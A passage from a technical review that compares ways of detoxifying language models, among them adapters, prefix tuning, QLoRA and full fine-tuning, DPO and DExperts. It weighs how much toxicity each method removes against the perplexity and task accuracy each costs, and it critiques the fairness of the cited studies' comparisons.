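|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.57 | 59% | 10.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.47 | 43% | 10.40 |
| Adapter, width 256 | 0.49 | 46% | 10.34 |
| Adapter, width 512 | 0.49 | 45% | 10.36 |
| Adapter, width 1024 | 0.48 | 45% | 10.39 |
| Prefix, 128 positions | 0.51 | 49% | 10.35 |
| Prefix, 256 positions | 0.51 | 48% | 10.45 |
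| Prefix, 512 positions | 0.52 | 50% | 10.56 |

Adapters left the model slightly more toxic than full fine-tuning did and slightly better at predicting text. Widening the adapter brought both measures closer to those of full fine-tuning. This is roughly what the weaker-learning hypothesis predicts. Wang and colleagues likewise see no significant advantage for adapters at this model size.

Prefix tuning lowered the toxicity probability by 9 to 11 points, compared with 16 for full fine-tuning. Longer prefixes worsened perplexity without reducing toxicity.

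The researchers give two possible explanations. An adapter has about twice as many trainable parameters as a prefix when the adapter's width equals the prefix's length, so it has more capacity to change the model. A longer prefix would add capacity, but it would also put more irrelevant context before the text, which hurts prediction and slows generation.

The first explanation, the number of trainable weights, cannot fully account for their results. An adapter of width 256 has about as many trainable weights as a prefix of 512 positions, yet it reached a lower toxicity probability (46% against 50%) and a lower perplexity (10.34 against 10.56). Irrelevant context could explain why perplexity rose with prefix length, but it doesn't explain why the shortest prefix still left a toxicity probability of 49% when its perplexity was about as good as an adapter's. Perhaps a prefix is a weak way to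 change behavior learned in pretraining, a limit that Lester and colleagues suspected in prompt tuning.

### Adapters on the two largest models

For the models with 8.3 billion and 530 billion weights, Wang and colleagues used adapters of width 1024 and changed the stopping rule. They trained the adapter model until it was about as toxic as the fully fine-tuned one, then compared the two models' perplexity and accuracy. Because toxicity is matched, this comparison can distinguish between the two hypotheses about frozen weights.

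| Model and data | Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Rise in log-loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion, original | None | 59% | 7.86 | | 60.0% |
| 8.3 billion, DAPT | Full fine-tuning | 45% | 8.12 | 0.033 | 59.1% |
| 8.3 billion, DAPT | Adapter | 45% | 7.99 | 0.016 | 59.4% |
| 8.3 billion, SGEAT | Full fine-tuning | 38% | 8.91 | 0.125 | 59.1% |
| 8.3 billion, SGEAT | Adapter | 38% | 8.88 | 0.122 | 59.0% |
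| 530 billion, original | None | 59% | 6.27 | | 64.6% |
| 530 billion, DAPT | Full fine-tuning | 49% | 7.32 | 0.155 | 63.4% |
| 530 billion, DAPT | Adapter | 49% | 6.69 | 0.065 | 63.7% |
| 530 billion, SGEAT | Full fine-tuning | 43% | 7.86 | 0.226 | 62.6% |
| 530 billion, SGEAT | Adapter | 41% | 7.22 | 0.141 | 63.3% |

On the largest model, adapters avoided 58% of the rise in log-loss that full fine-tuning caused under DAPT, and 38% under SGEAT. Under DAPT, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from 15.9% to 14.9% with adapters and to 13.7% with full fine-tuning.

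The benefit was much smaller on the 8.3-billion-weight model, at 0.016 with DAPT and 0.003 with SGEAT, compared with 0.090 and 0.085 on the largest. With DAPT, adapters avoided about half of the damage on both models, but the smaller model had much less damage to avoid. With SGEAT, they avoided only about 3% of the damage on the smaller model. The study has no model between these two sizes, so it cannot show where a substantial advantage begins.

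The larger models also had narrower adapters relative to their activations. The adapter's width stayed at 1024 while the activations grew, so the adapter was half as wide as the activations in the 1.3-billion-weight model, a quarter as wide in the 8.3-billion-weight model and a twentieth as wide in the largest. This much tighter bottleneck may be why the largest model's adapter protected more. An adapter about 200 numbers wide on the 8.3-billion-weight model would test this, but the researchers report none. The results for the 1.3-billion-weight model give the idea little support, since narrowing the adapter from 1024 to 256 improved perplexity only from 10.39 to 10.34.

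### Accuracy and human ratings

Adapters raised average accuracy by 0.3 points over full fine-tuning with DAPT, on both models. With SGEAT they raised it by 0.7 points on the largest model and lowered it by 0.1 on the smaller one. These are small differences for an average over nine tasks, but the results on single tasks vary much more. These are some of the scores for the largest model with SGEAT:

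| Task | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.9% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6% | 72.0% | 76.3% |
| HANS (whether one sentence follows from another) | 58.6% | 59.7% | 51.9% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 73.5% | 71.6% | 73.1% |

The adapter kept most of the model's ability on LAMBADA and BoolQ, where full fine-tuning lost about five points. But its score on HANS fell by almost eight points, which offset much of this gain in the average. HANS has two possible answers, and the four smaller models scored between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Full fine-tuning on twice as much generated text also brought the largest model down to 51.8%. The HANS score thus seems to move by several points for reasons that have little to do with adapters. Without HANS, the adapter's average advantage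 would be 1.7 points.

The result is weaker with the other training set, DAPT. The largest model's LAMBADA score fell by at least five points with both methods, to 70.7% after full fine-tuning and 71.9% with an adapter. Adapters did better than full fine-tuning on both task scores and perplexity, but the task scores don't show that adapters reliably preserve a particular ability.

The comparison depends on equal toxicity, so human ratings are a useful check on the Perspective API scores. People rated both SGEAT adapter models but not the DAPT ones. On a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic), the largest model averaged 0.38 with either the adapter or full fine-tuning, down from 0.42 for the original. The 8.3-billion-weight model averaged 0.33 with the adapter and 0.36 with full fine-tuning, although Perspective API scored the two equally. With only 300 prompts, that gap could easily be chance.

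The ratings therefore support the match. They also suggest that detoxification reduced toxicity less than the classifier scores indicate, since SGEAT lowered the largest model's human rating by 0.04 but its expected maximum toxicity by 0.11. The two reductions are not strictly comparable, because the raters saw continuations of up to 100 tokens instead of 20.

### Whether better full fine-tuning would close the gap

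Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The standard deviations in their appendix describe variation between prompts and between generated documents, not between training runs. For expected maximum toxicity, the standard deviation across about 99,000 prompts was about 0.25, which gives a standard error of 0.0008, so the choice of prompts adds almost no uncertainty. It is unknown how much the results would change if the training documents were in another random order. A difference of 0.09 in log-loss on the largest model is probably too big to be caused by the order, but the differences on the 8.3-billion-weight model, such as 0.003, may well be.

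A more serious doubt is whether the comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning was fair. The researchers stopped full fine-tuning after three epochs at every model size, a rule of thumb that they found to work well and that matched earlier practice, but they chose the adapter's stopping point by its toxicity. They used one learning rate for each model and report no search for a better one.

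For the largest model, Wang and colleagues also plotted toxicity against perplexity after one, three and five epochs of full fine-tuning. Toxicity fell steeply at first while perplexity hardly changed, and then the curve flattened. With SGEAT, the first three epochs lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.57 to 0.46 and raised log-loss by 0.226. The next two lowered toxicity only to 0.44 and raised log-loss by another 0.203. Each 0.01 reduction in toxicity therefore came with a log-loss increase of about 0.02 in the first three epochs and about 0.10 in the next two.

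On such a curve, a small mismatch in toxicity can be mistaken for a large difference in ability. Two scores that both round to 0.46 could differ by almost 0.01, which at the later rate would more than account for the adapter's advantage. With SGEAT, however, the mismatch seems to favor full fine-tuning, because the adapter model had the lower toxicity probability, 41% against 43%. In another run, full fine-tuning on 100,000 generated documents also reached 41%, but its perplexity was 7.92, compared with 7.22 for the adapter model, a gap of 0.093 in log-loss. Rounding therefore probably doesn't explain the SGEAT result, though it could explain part of the DAPT one.

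Toxicity was still falling after three epochs, so stopping the same run earlier would have given a better perplexity but a more toxic model. Full fine-tuning would need a different recipe to reach the same toxicity with a smaller increase in perplexity.

The run with extra data gives a clue to what such a recipe might be. It trained for three epochs on 100,000 documents, or 300,000 document readings, and raised log-loss by 0.234. The five-epoch run used 50,000 documents, or 250,000 readings, but raised log-loss by 0.429. Average accuracy was 62.0% after the three-epoch run and 58.8% after the five-epoch run, while final toxicity was similar, at 0.45 and 0.44. The five-epoch run did more damage with less total training, which suggests that repeating the same documents was a major cause.

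Wang and colleagues describe this late damage as overfitting, in which a model fits its training documents too closely. An adapter trains only a small fraction of the weights, so it may be less able to overfit. If this is why it helped, full fine-tuning might also benefit from more documents and fewer repetitions. The researchers report no SGEAT run in which the model saw several hundred thousand documents only once each.

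A lower learning rate is the other candidate. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a study of supervised fine-tuning (SFT, further training on chosen example texts), reports that smaller learning rates can greatly reduce the loss of general ability while keeping performance on the new task comparable. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that several studies of forgetting relied on fixed training recipes, as the adapter comparison did. The largest model was already trained at half the learning rate of the others, but that rate may still have been too high.

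The matched comparison gives some support to the confinement hypothesis, because the adapter lost less at equal toxicity. It supports the narrower claim that adapters beat one particular way of fully fine-tuning a very large model, but does not establish that they would beat well-tuned full fine-tuning.

### The effect of the training data

The choice of training data usually mattered more than the choice between adapters and full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning on the 8.3-billion-weight model, switching from DAPT's training data to SGEAT's lowered the toxicity probability by 7 points and raised log-loss by 0.093. Switching from full fine-tuning to adapters changed log-loss by at most 0.016 and left the toxicity probability the same. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, the same change of data lowered the toxicity probability by 6 points and raised log-loss by 0.073. Switching to adapters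 changed the toxicity probability by at most 3 points and log-loss by at most 0.006.

The largest model was the only one on which the training method affected log-loss as much as the data did. Switching from DAPT to SGEAT raised log-loss by 0.071 with full fine-tuning, and switching from full fine-tuning to adapters lowered it by 0.085 to 0.090. Making both changes gave a toxicity probability of 41% instead of 49%, a slightly better perplexity (7.22 instead of 7.32) and nearly the same accuracy (63.3% instead of 63.4%). Adapters therefore allowed the largest model to use the more effective training set without an extra loss of ability. This was not true of the 8.3-billion-weight model, which had a perplexity of 8.88 with SGEAT and adapters, compared with 8.12 with DAPT and full fine-tuning.

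A developer can also mix the two training sets. With equal parts of each, full fine-tuning gave the 1.3-billion-weight model an expected maximum toxicity of 0.46 and a perplexity of 10.67. Both figures fall between those for DAPT (0.47 and 10.40) and SGEAT (0.43 and 11.19). Wang and colleagues generally recommend SGEAT with adapters, but recommend a mixture with parameter-efficient training when low perplexity is especially important.

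### DExperts and the cost of stronger detoxification

All the models above still produced toxic text for more than a third of the prompts, apart from the smallest one with SGEAT. DExperts removes much more toxicity. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, combine a frozen base model with two others, an "expert" fine-tuned on nontoxic text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text. If the three models give a possible next token the probabilities p, p⁺ and p⁻, its new probability is proportional to

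p × (p⁺ / p⁻)^α,

where α sets the strength of the steering. A token becomes less likely if the anti-expert favors it more than the expert does.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to their 1.3-billion-weight model. They used the DAPT model as the expert and trained the anti-expert on 150,000 toxic web documents. The toxicity probability fell from 59% to 18%, far below the 37% that SGEAT reached. But perplexity rose from 10.18 to 19.87, and average accuracy fell from 54.3% to 46.2%. The original 126-million-weight model, less than a tenth of the size, did better on both, with a perplexity of 17.76 and an accuracy of 46.7%. (The paper's text gives the fall in accuracy as 9.4 points, but its table shows 8.1. The larger figure belongs to a combination of DExperts and SGEAT.)

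The damage varied by task. Accuracy fell from 40.8% to 25.3% on RACE, a reading test with four options, and from 73.7% to 52.6% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options. Both of the lower scores are close to chance. On LAMBADA, the model still scored 58.0%, well above the smallest model's 41.7%.

In the original tests of DExperts on GPT-2 Large, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that the perplexity of its output rose only from 25.45 to 32.41, about as much as with DAPT. Human raters judged its fluency equal to that of GPT-2. The models and the experts' training data differed, but the results probably differ mainly because perplexity was measured differently. Liu and colleagues measured the perplexity of generated text, and their sampling procedure excludes every token outside the base model's list of likely ones. The output therefore remains plausible even when the combined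 probabilities are distorted.

Those distortions affect held-out perplexity at every word of a real text. Suppose the expert gives a harmless word a probability of 8% and the anti-expert gives it 10%, only because the two models learned from different documents. With α = 2, the setting Liu and colleagues used, the formula multiplies the word's probability by 0.8², or 0.64, before rescaling. Many such small disagreements can raise perplexity considerably without making the output read badly.

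Freezing a model's weights does not by itself protect its abilities. DExperts left the base model unchanged, but the combined system's log-loss rose by 0.669, about seven times the increase from full fine-tuning on SGEAT data. The system also took three times as long to generate text.

Rejection sampling, a simpler addition, came close to the same toxicity with less apparent damage. The model writes up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that Perspective API rates as nontoxic, and returns the least toxic if none passes. This lowered the original model's toxicity probability to 39%, or 21% when combined with SGEAT. Wang and colleagues list a perplexity of 11.19 for the combination, but that is the figure for the SGEAT model alone and leaves out the effect of discarding continuations. The toxicity figure also makes the combination look better than it is, because Perspective API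 both chose the continuations and scored them.

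## Two comparisons with different results, and whether weaker training explains them

On their two largest models, Wang and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning at equal toxicity. Two other studies compared methods without matching toxicity, and their results conflict. In one, QLoRA left a model more toxic than full fine-tuning did. In the other, a frozen model with a trained prompt produced less toxic text than a fully fine-tuned one. Either difference could come from how much each method changed the model, rather than from freezing the weights.

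### Direct preference optimization

The first study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected continuation y⁻. For detoxification, y⁺ is harmless and y⁻ is toxic, so the model learns to write milder continuations, not to refuse. The loss for one example is

L = −log σ(z), where z = β [log (p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))].

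Here p is a probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the same probability under the original model, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

When training starts, p equals p₀, so z is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the harmless continuation and makes the toxic one 100 times less likely. The bracket becomes log 2 + log 100 = 5.3, z becomes 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.46. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(z), which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.37. DPO therefore changes the weights less for pairs that the model already separates well.

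Ordinary training on nontoxic text gives the model only examples of what to write, while DPO also gives it examples of what to avoid. But DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the nontoxic and toxic continuations, so training can lower the loss by making both less likely, as long as the toxic one falls further. The loss also has no term that directly preserves the model's predictions on other text.

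Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built the training pairs that several later studies reused. They used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and generated the preferred continuations with GPT-2. For the rejected ones, they used PPLM to steer the model toward toxicity. This produced 24,576 pairs, although training on GPT-2 Medium converged after about 6,000. Training lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. Its held-out perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.34, an increase of 0.073 in log-loss.

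### QLoRA and full fine-tuning on BLOOM

Li and colleagues trained six models on the same English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. They fully fine-tuned the two smallest and used QLoRA with rank 64 on the other four. The perplexities in the table are for generated text.

| Model | Training | Toxicity probability, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
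| mGPT, 1.3 billion | Full | 46.8%, 3.9% | 18.74, 23.68 | 26% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | Full | 45.6%, 6.3% | 18.56, 25.38 | 37% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | QLoRA | 49.2%, 14.5% | 19.07, 21.59 | 13% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | QLoRA | 55.5%, 21.4% | 14.31, 17.01 | 19% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | QLoRA | 64.2%, 20.1% | 16.27, 19.93 | 22% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | QLoRA | 56.8%, 23.2% | 15.84, 18.32 | 16% |

Full fine-tuning reduced the probability of toxicity by 86% to 92%, and QLoRA reduced it by 59% to 71%. Perplexity rose less with QLoRA. The QLoRA models were also larger, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of model size using this table.

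Li and colleagues therefore trained BLOOM-1.7B both ways, with the same number of steps and the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). The QLoRA model remained more toxic. They suggest that QLoRA achieves less in the same number of steps because it trains far fewer weights. They show the QLoRA model's toxicity only in a chart and do not report its perplexity, so it is unclear whether the model also kept more of its ability.

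A second experiment suggests that it probably did. Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned mGPT at five learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.00001. As the rate increased, toxicity fell and the perplexity of the output rose. Part of that rise is a harmless effect of the toxic prompts in the test. Still, the experiment shows that full fine-tuning can produce models ranging from toxic and fluent to less toxic and less fluent. A comparison at one learning rate includes only one of these models. The more toxic QLoRA model may simply resemble one fully fine-tuned at a lower learning rate.

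The variety of the output fits less well with the idea that QLoRA simply changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. The proportion of distinct word pairs in Aya-23's continuations fell from 0.78 to 0.66 after QLoRA training, while in mGPT's it fell only from 0.83 to 0.81 after full fine-tuning. Both BLOOM models kept their variety, so the difference may come from the models and not the method.

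### Prompt tuning for rewriting toxic sentences

He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Prompt Once*, studied a different task, in which a model must rewrite someone else's toxic sentence in polite language without changing its meaning. They call their method prompt tuning, but for this task they used Li and Liang's prefix tuning, which trains vectors at every layer.

The comparison with full fine-tuning used T5-large and Parallel, a dataset of 886 training pairs and 222 test sentences. BLEU measures how many short word sequences one text shares with another.

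| Output | Average toxicity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.437 | 0.795 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.396 | 0.754 |
| Human rewrites | 0.178 | 0.491 |

He and colleagues conclude that prefix tuning removed more toxicity and that full fine-tuning produced more fluent sentences. But an unedited sentence gets a perfect BLEU score of 1.000 and a human rewrite only 0.491, so the scores must measure similarity to the toxic original, not fluency. A lower score means that the model changed more words, so the frozen model may have lower toxicity and lower BLEU simply because it edited more.

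Dividing the reduction in toxicity by the loss in BLEU gives a rough measure of how efficient a model's edits were. Full fine-tuning lowered toxicity by 0.318 and BLEU by 0.205, a ratio of 1.55. Prefix tuning lowered them by 0.359 and 0.246, a ratio of 1.46. Full fine-tuning was slightly more efficient by this measure, but the measure favors the model that edits less, because the first edits to a sentence usually remove the worst words and later ones achieve less.

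The difference in toxicity, 0.041, is also small for a test of 222 sentences. The prefix-tuned model's average score was below 0.4, but a third of its outputs scored above 0.7, so scores varied widely. If their standard deviation was about 0.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, and chance could produce a difference this large. Using the same sentences for both methods reduces this uncertainty somewhat.

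More training data had a much larger effect. He et al. trained a prefix for the smaller T5-base on ParaDetox, a dataset with 9,551 training pairs, and tested it on Parallel. Average toxicity fell to 0.251, compared with 0.408 for a prefix trained on Parallel itself. That is close to the 0.242 of DetoxBART, a different model that other researchers had fully fine-tuned on ParaDetox. Longer training also helped. Average toxicity with the T5-large prefix was 0.616 after one pass through the Parallel data and 0.396 after five.

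When prefix tuning failed, it often left the sentence unchanged. On ParaDetox, 88 of T5-large's 2,388 outputs still scored above 0.7, and 52 of those were exact copies of the input. This suggests that the model had not learned to edit reliably, rather than that it edited badly.

The experiment is evidence that a frozen T5 can learn to rewrite toxic sentences about as well as a fully fine-tuned one. It did not measure the models' other abilities, so it cannot show whether freezing prevented forgetting.

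### LoRA needs a higher learning rate

A more specific problem with the BLOOM comparison is that the same hyperparameters do not suit both methods equally well. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning tools, compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at many learning rates. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For runs of up to about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a factor of 15.

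Part of the reason is that LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. The effective learning rate is low at first and rises during training, which explains why short runs need a higher learning rate. Thinking Machines have no full explanation for the factor of ten.

Other experiments found a difference of roughly the same size. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that, when training on questions and answers, LoRA's best learning rate was 0.0005 for programming and 0.0002 for mathematics, compared with 0.00005 and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. The ratio varies, however. In one experiment with ordinary program code, the same researchers settled on 0.00001 for both methods. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best rate can stay roughly constant as the rank grows or fall in inverse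 proportion to it, depending on LoRA's starting values and scaling factor.

Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both versions of BLOOM-1.7B. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* describes reusing the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA as a common mistake. If the usual tenfold difference applies, QLoRA trained at about a tenth of its best rate.

The scaling constant α probably made this worse. For their larger models, Li and colleagues set α to 16, half the value that Thinking Machines used. Since B starts at zero, the first change to the model's weights is proportional to α times B's learning rate, so halving α halves that change. LoRA would then need an even higher learning rate to start as fast.

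In the mGPT sweep, full fine-tuning at a low learning rate left the model more toxic and gave its output lower perplexity than higher rates did. QLoRA similarly left BLOOM-1.7B more toxic than full fine-tuning did. This is what one would expect if freezing had no effect of its own and QLoRA simply trained the model too weakly.

Some evidence suggests that a low learning rate was not the only problem. Li and colleagues trained their larger QLoRA models for up to 20 epochs instead of 5, stopping when validation loss no longer improved, and these models still had toxicity probabilities of 14% to 23%. Longer training should have made up for much of the effect of a low rate. But none of these models has a fully fine-tuned counterpart, and a very low rate can slow progress so much that early stopping ends the run too soon. Thinking Machines tested supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning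 but not DPO, so the best learning-rate factor for detoxification could be different.

The number of trainable weights is a weaker explanation. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning until the training data exceeded what the added weights could store. They estimate that text typically contains at most one bit of information per token and that each weight can store two bits. Even if each of the 24,576 training pairs had 200 tokens, they would contain only about 5 million bits. A LoRA for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights at rank 1 and about 190 million at rank 64. By this estimate, QLoRA had many times the capacity the task required.

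### Whether a low-rank update can do what DPO does

Capacity estimates do not show which changes detoxification needs. If it needed many independent changes in each matrix, a low rank could still be an obstacle. Studies of how DPO works inside a model provide some evidence on whether detoxification needs that many.

The feed-forward part of each layer consists of thousands of neurons. For an input vector x, neuron i computes an activation mᵢ, which depends on how well x matches a vector kᵢ, and adds mᵢvᵢ to the layer's output. The fixed vector vᵢ makes some words more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on GPT-2 Medium's activations to find a direction that separates toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose vᵢ points in that direction. Some of these vectors promote swearwords, and others insults about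 intelligence or character.

Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's last layer lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305. But DPO left the vectors almost unchanged. After DPO, every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Small changes throughout the network shifted the inputs x away from the vectors kᵢ that trigger toxic neurons, so these neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

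Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's effect comes from the most toxic neurons. In four models that had not undergone DPO, they set only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO values. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. (An earlier version of the study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, gave a figure of 31.8%.) The rest came from small shifts in nearly all neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from the toxic direction and the others moved it toward that direction, with a net reduction in toxicity.

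This is compatible with a result from Li and colleagues that seems to contradict it. They found that 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons each promote toxic words in several languages, and suppressing them lowered average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032. Strongly suppressing a few toxic neurons is enough to detoxify a model, but DPO suppresses them only mildly, and most of its effect comes from changes elsewhere in the model.

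A change that is spread over all the neurons may sound like one that LoRA cannot make, but this does not follow. Suppose LoRA adds a rank-1 update baᵀ to the matrix whose rows are the vectors kᵢ. The input to neuron i then changes by

bᵢ (a · x).

The vector a determines which inputs trigger the change, and each neuron has its own bᵢ, which can be positive or negative. A single direction can therefore raise the activations of thousands of neurons and lower those of thousands of others. Whether rank 1 would be enough in practice is unknown, but the wide spread of DPO's changes is no reason to think rank 64 is too low.

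Yang and colleagues made a similar change without training any weights. While the model runs, they shift the activations of 55% of its neurons by 1%, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. The next table compares this method with DPO. F1 measures how closely the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the real ones.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, editing | Rise in log-loss, DPO | Rise in log-loss, editing | F1, original | F1, DPO | F1, editing |
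|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B is almost exactly matched, because DPO and editing reached the same toxicity. DPO raised held-out perplexity from 7.0 to 14.7, while editing raised it only to 7.1. So a weight change that is tiny by cosine similarity can still do considerable damage. On F1, however, DPO lost almost nothing and editing lost 13%. This may be because perplexity depends on the probabilities of all the words in a real text, whereas F1 depends only on the words the model writes. The comparison somewhat favors editing, because Yang and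 colleagues tried several settings for it and the table shows the best compromise.

### Whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less

A higher learning rate would probably make QLoRA reduce toxicity more, but it might also remove any advantage QLoRA has in preserving the model's abilities. The best available evidence on this comes from experiments on other tasks, where researchers tuned both methods.

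In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. One version of the training used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text from each field, and the other used questions and answers. They measured older abilities by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. The scores for the new skill are each method's best, while those for older abilities come mostly from late in training.

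| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA rank 256 | Older abilities, full | Older abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, ordinary text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, ordinary text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

For code, weaker learning cannot fully explain why LoRA forgot less. When trained on questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. The researchers also tried two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, weight decay (pulling weights toward zero) and dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training). Neither reduced forgetting, so LoRA's constraint evidently did something that these did not, which supports the confinement hypothesis.

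Models trained on mathematics with LoRA forgot almost as much as fully fine-tuned ones, and they learned far less from ordinary mathematical text. When the researchers plotted learning against forgetting, full fine-tuning had the better tradeoff for mathematics, while LoRA had the better one for code.

They suggest that mathematics in English is closer than code to the pretraining data, which would explain why lower ranks were enough to learn it. Detoxification on Wikipedia prompts is presumably closer still. If LoRA's advantage shrinks as tasks get closer to the pretraining data, it may be small for detoxification, but nobody has tested this directly.

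In a further experiment, the researchers trained the same model on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of conversations and exercises. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had learned the most and forgotten less than LoRA. Its results then got worse, and after six epochs it had forgotten more than any of the LoRA models. LoRA needed about four epochs to reach its best results. Either method could therefore have appeared to protect the model better, depending on when the two were compared. The adapter results on the 530-billion-weight model may also depend on when training stopped.

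### Intruder dimensions and the cost of a high learning rate

Shuttleworth and colleagues, whose LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones at equal accuracy but forgot more at high learning rates, trace this forgetting to a side effect of LoRA. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part takes the component of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by the number σᵢ and sends the result out along uᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ have the most influence. Full fine-tuning mostly makes slight adjustments to the existing parts. LoRA often adds new ones with a large σ and an output direction unlike any in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Formally, an output direction y of the new matrix is an intruder if

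maxᵢ cos(y, uᵢ) < ε,

where the uᵢ are the original output directions and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

A direction can be unlike every original direction even though the original ones together span the whole space. For example, a direction that mixes 4,096 of them equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each. An intruder dimension thus combines many old directions that were separate in the original model.

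Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on one classification task at several learning rates. The number of intruder dimensions rose with the learning rate and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they reduced the singular value of the largest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting it to 30% of its original value undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. When they weakened original directions of similar size, forgetting increased.

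LoRA models with the scaling constant α fixed at 8 learned new tasks as well as those with α set to twice the rank, but they had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. Intruder dimensions also accumulated when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession and merged each LoRA update into the weights. These LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one. A developer who detoxifies a model with LoRA and later merges in further updates could face the same problem.

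The learning rate for detoxification with QLoRA can therefore be too low or too high. At 0.00001, BLOOM-1.7B probably learned too little for a fair comparison with the fully fine-tuned model. A much higher rate would probably lower its toxicity, but might also add enough intruder dimensions to cancel any advantage QLoRA has in reducing forgetting. A matched comparison would need a sweep of learning rates for both QLoRA and full fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues ran one only for full fine-tuning on mGPT.

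## Training a small module on toxic text and subtracting it

The studies compared so far train a model toward harmless text. A developer can instead train a small added module on toxic text, then push the frozen model away from the module's behavior. Some researchers do this at every token by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the module. Others subtract the module's weights from the model's once, before deployment.

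Both approaches assume that a module trained on toxic text contains toxicity and little else. If it also contains grammar, knowledge or the informal style of online comments, subtracting the module will damage those too.

### Subtraction at each token

Niu and colleagues call their method DetoxiGen. They used prompt tuning to train 100 input vectors on about 160,000 online comments that most annotators had judged toxic. The frozen model writes toxic text when its input includes these vectors and is otherwise unchanged.

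For each possible next token, the system computes the probability p from the original model and q from the toxic copy. It then replaces p with

p′ = p + α(p − q),

where α sets the strength of the subtraction. It changes negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then rescales them so that they add up to 1. Only tokens that nucleus sampling would allow under the original model can be chosen, so the subtraction cannot promote an implausible word.

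Suppose the text so far is "He is a" and three words are allowed. With α = 5, the value that Niu and colleagues chose, the calculation runs as follows:

| Next word | Original model, p | Toxic copy, q | p + 5(p − q) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 82% |
| big | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 18% |
| liar | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30, set to 0 | 0% |

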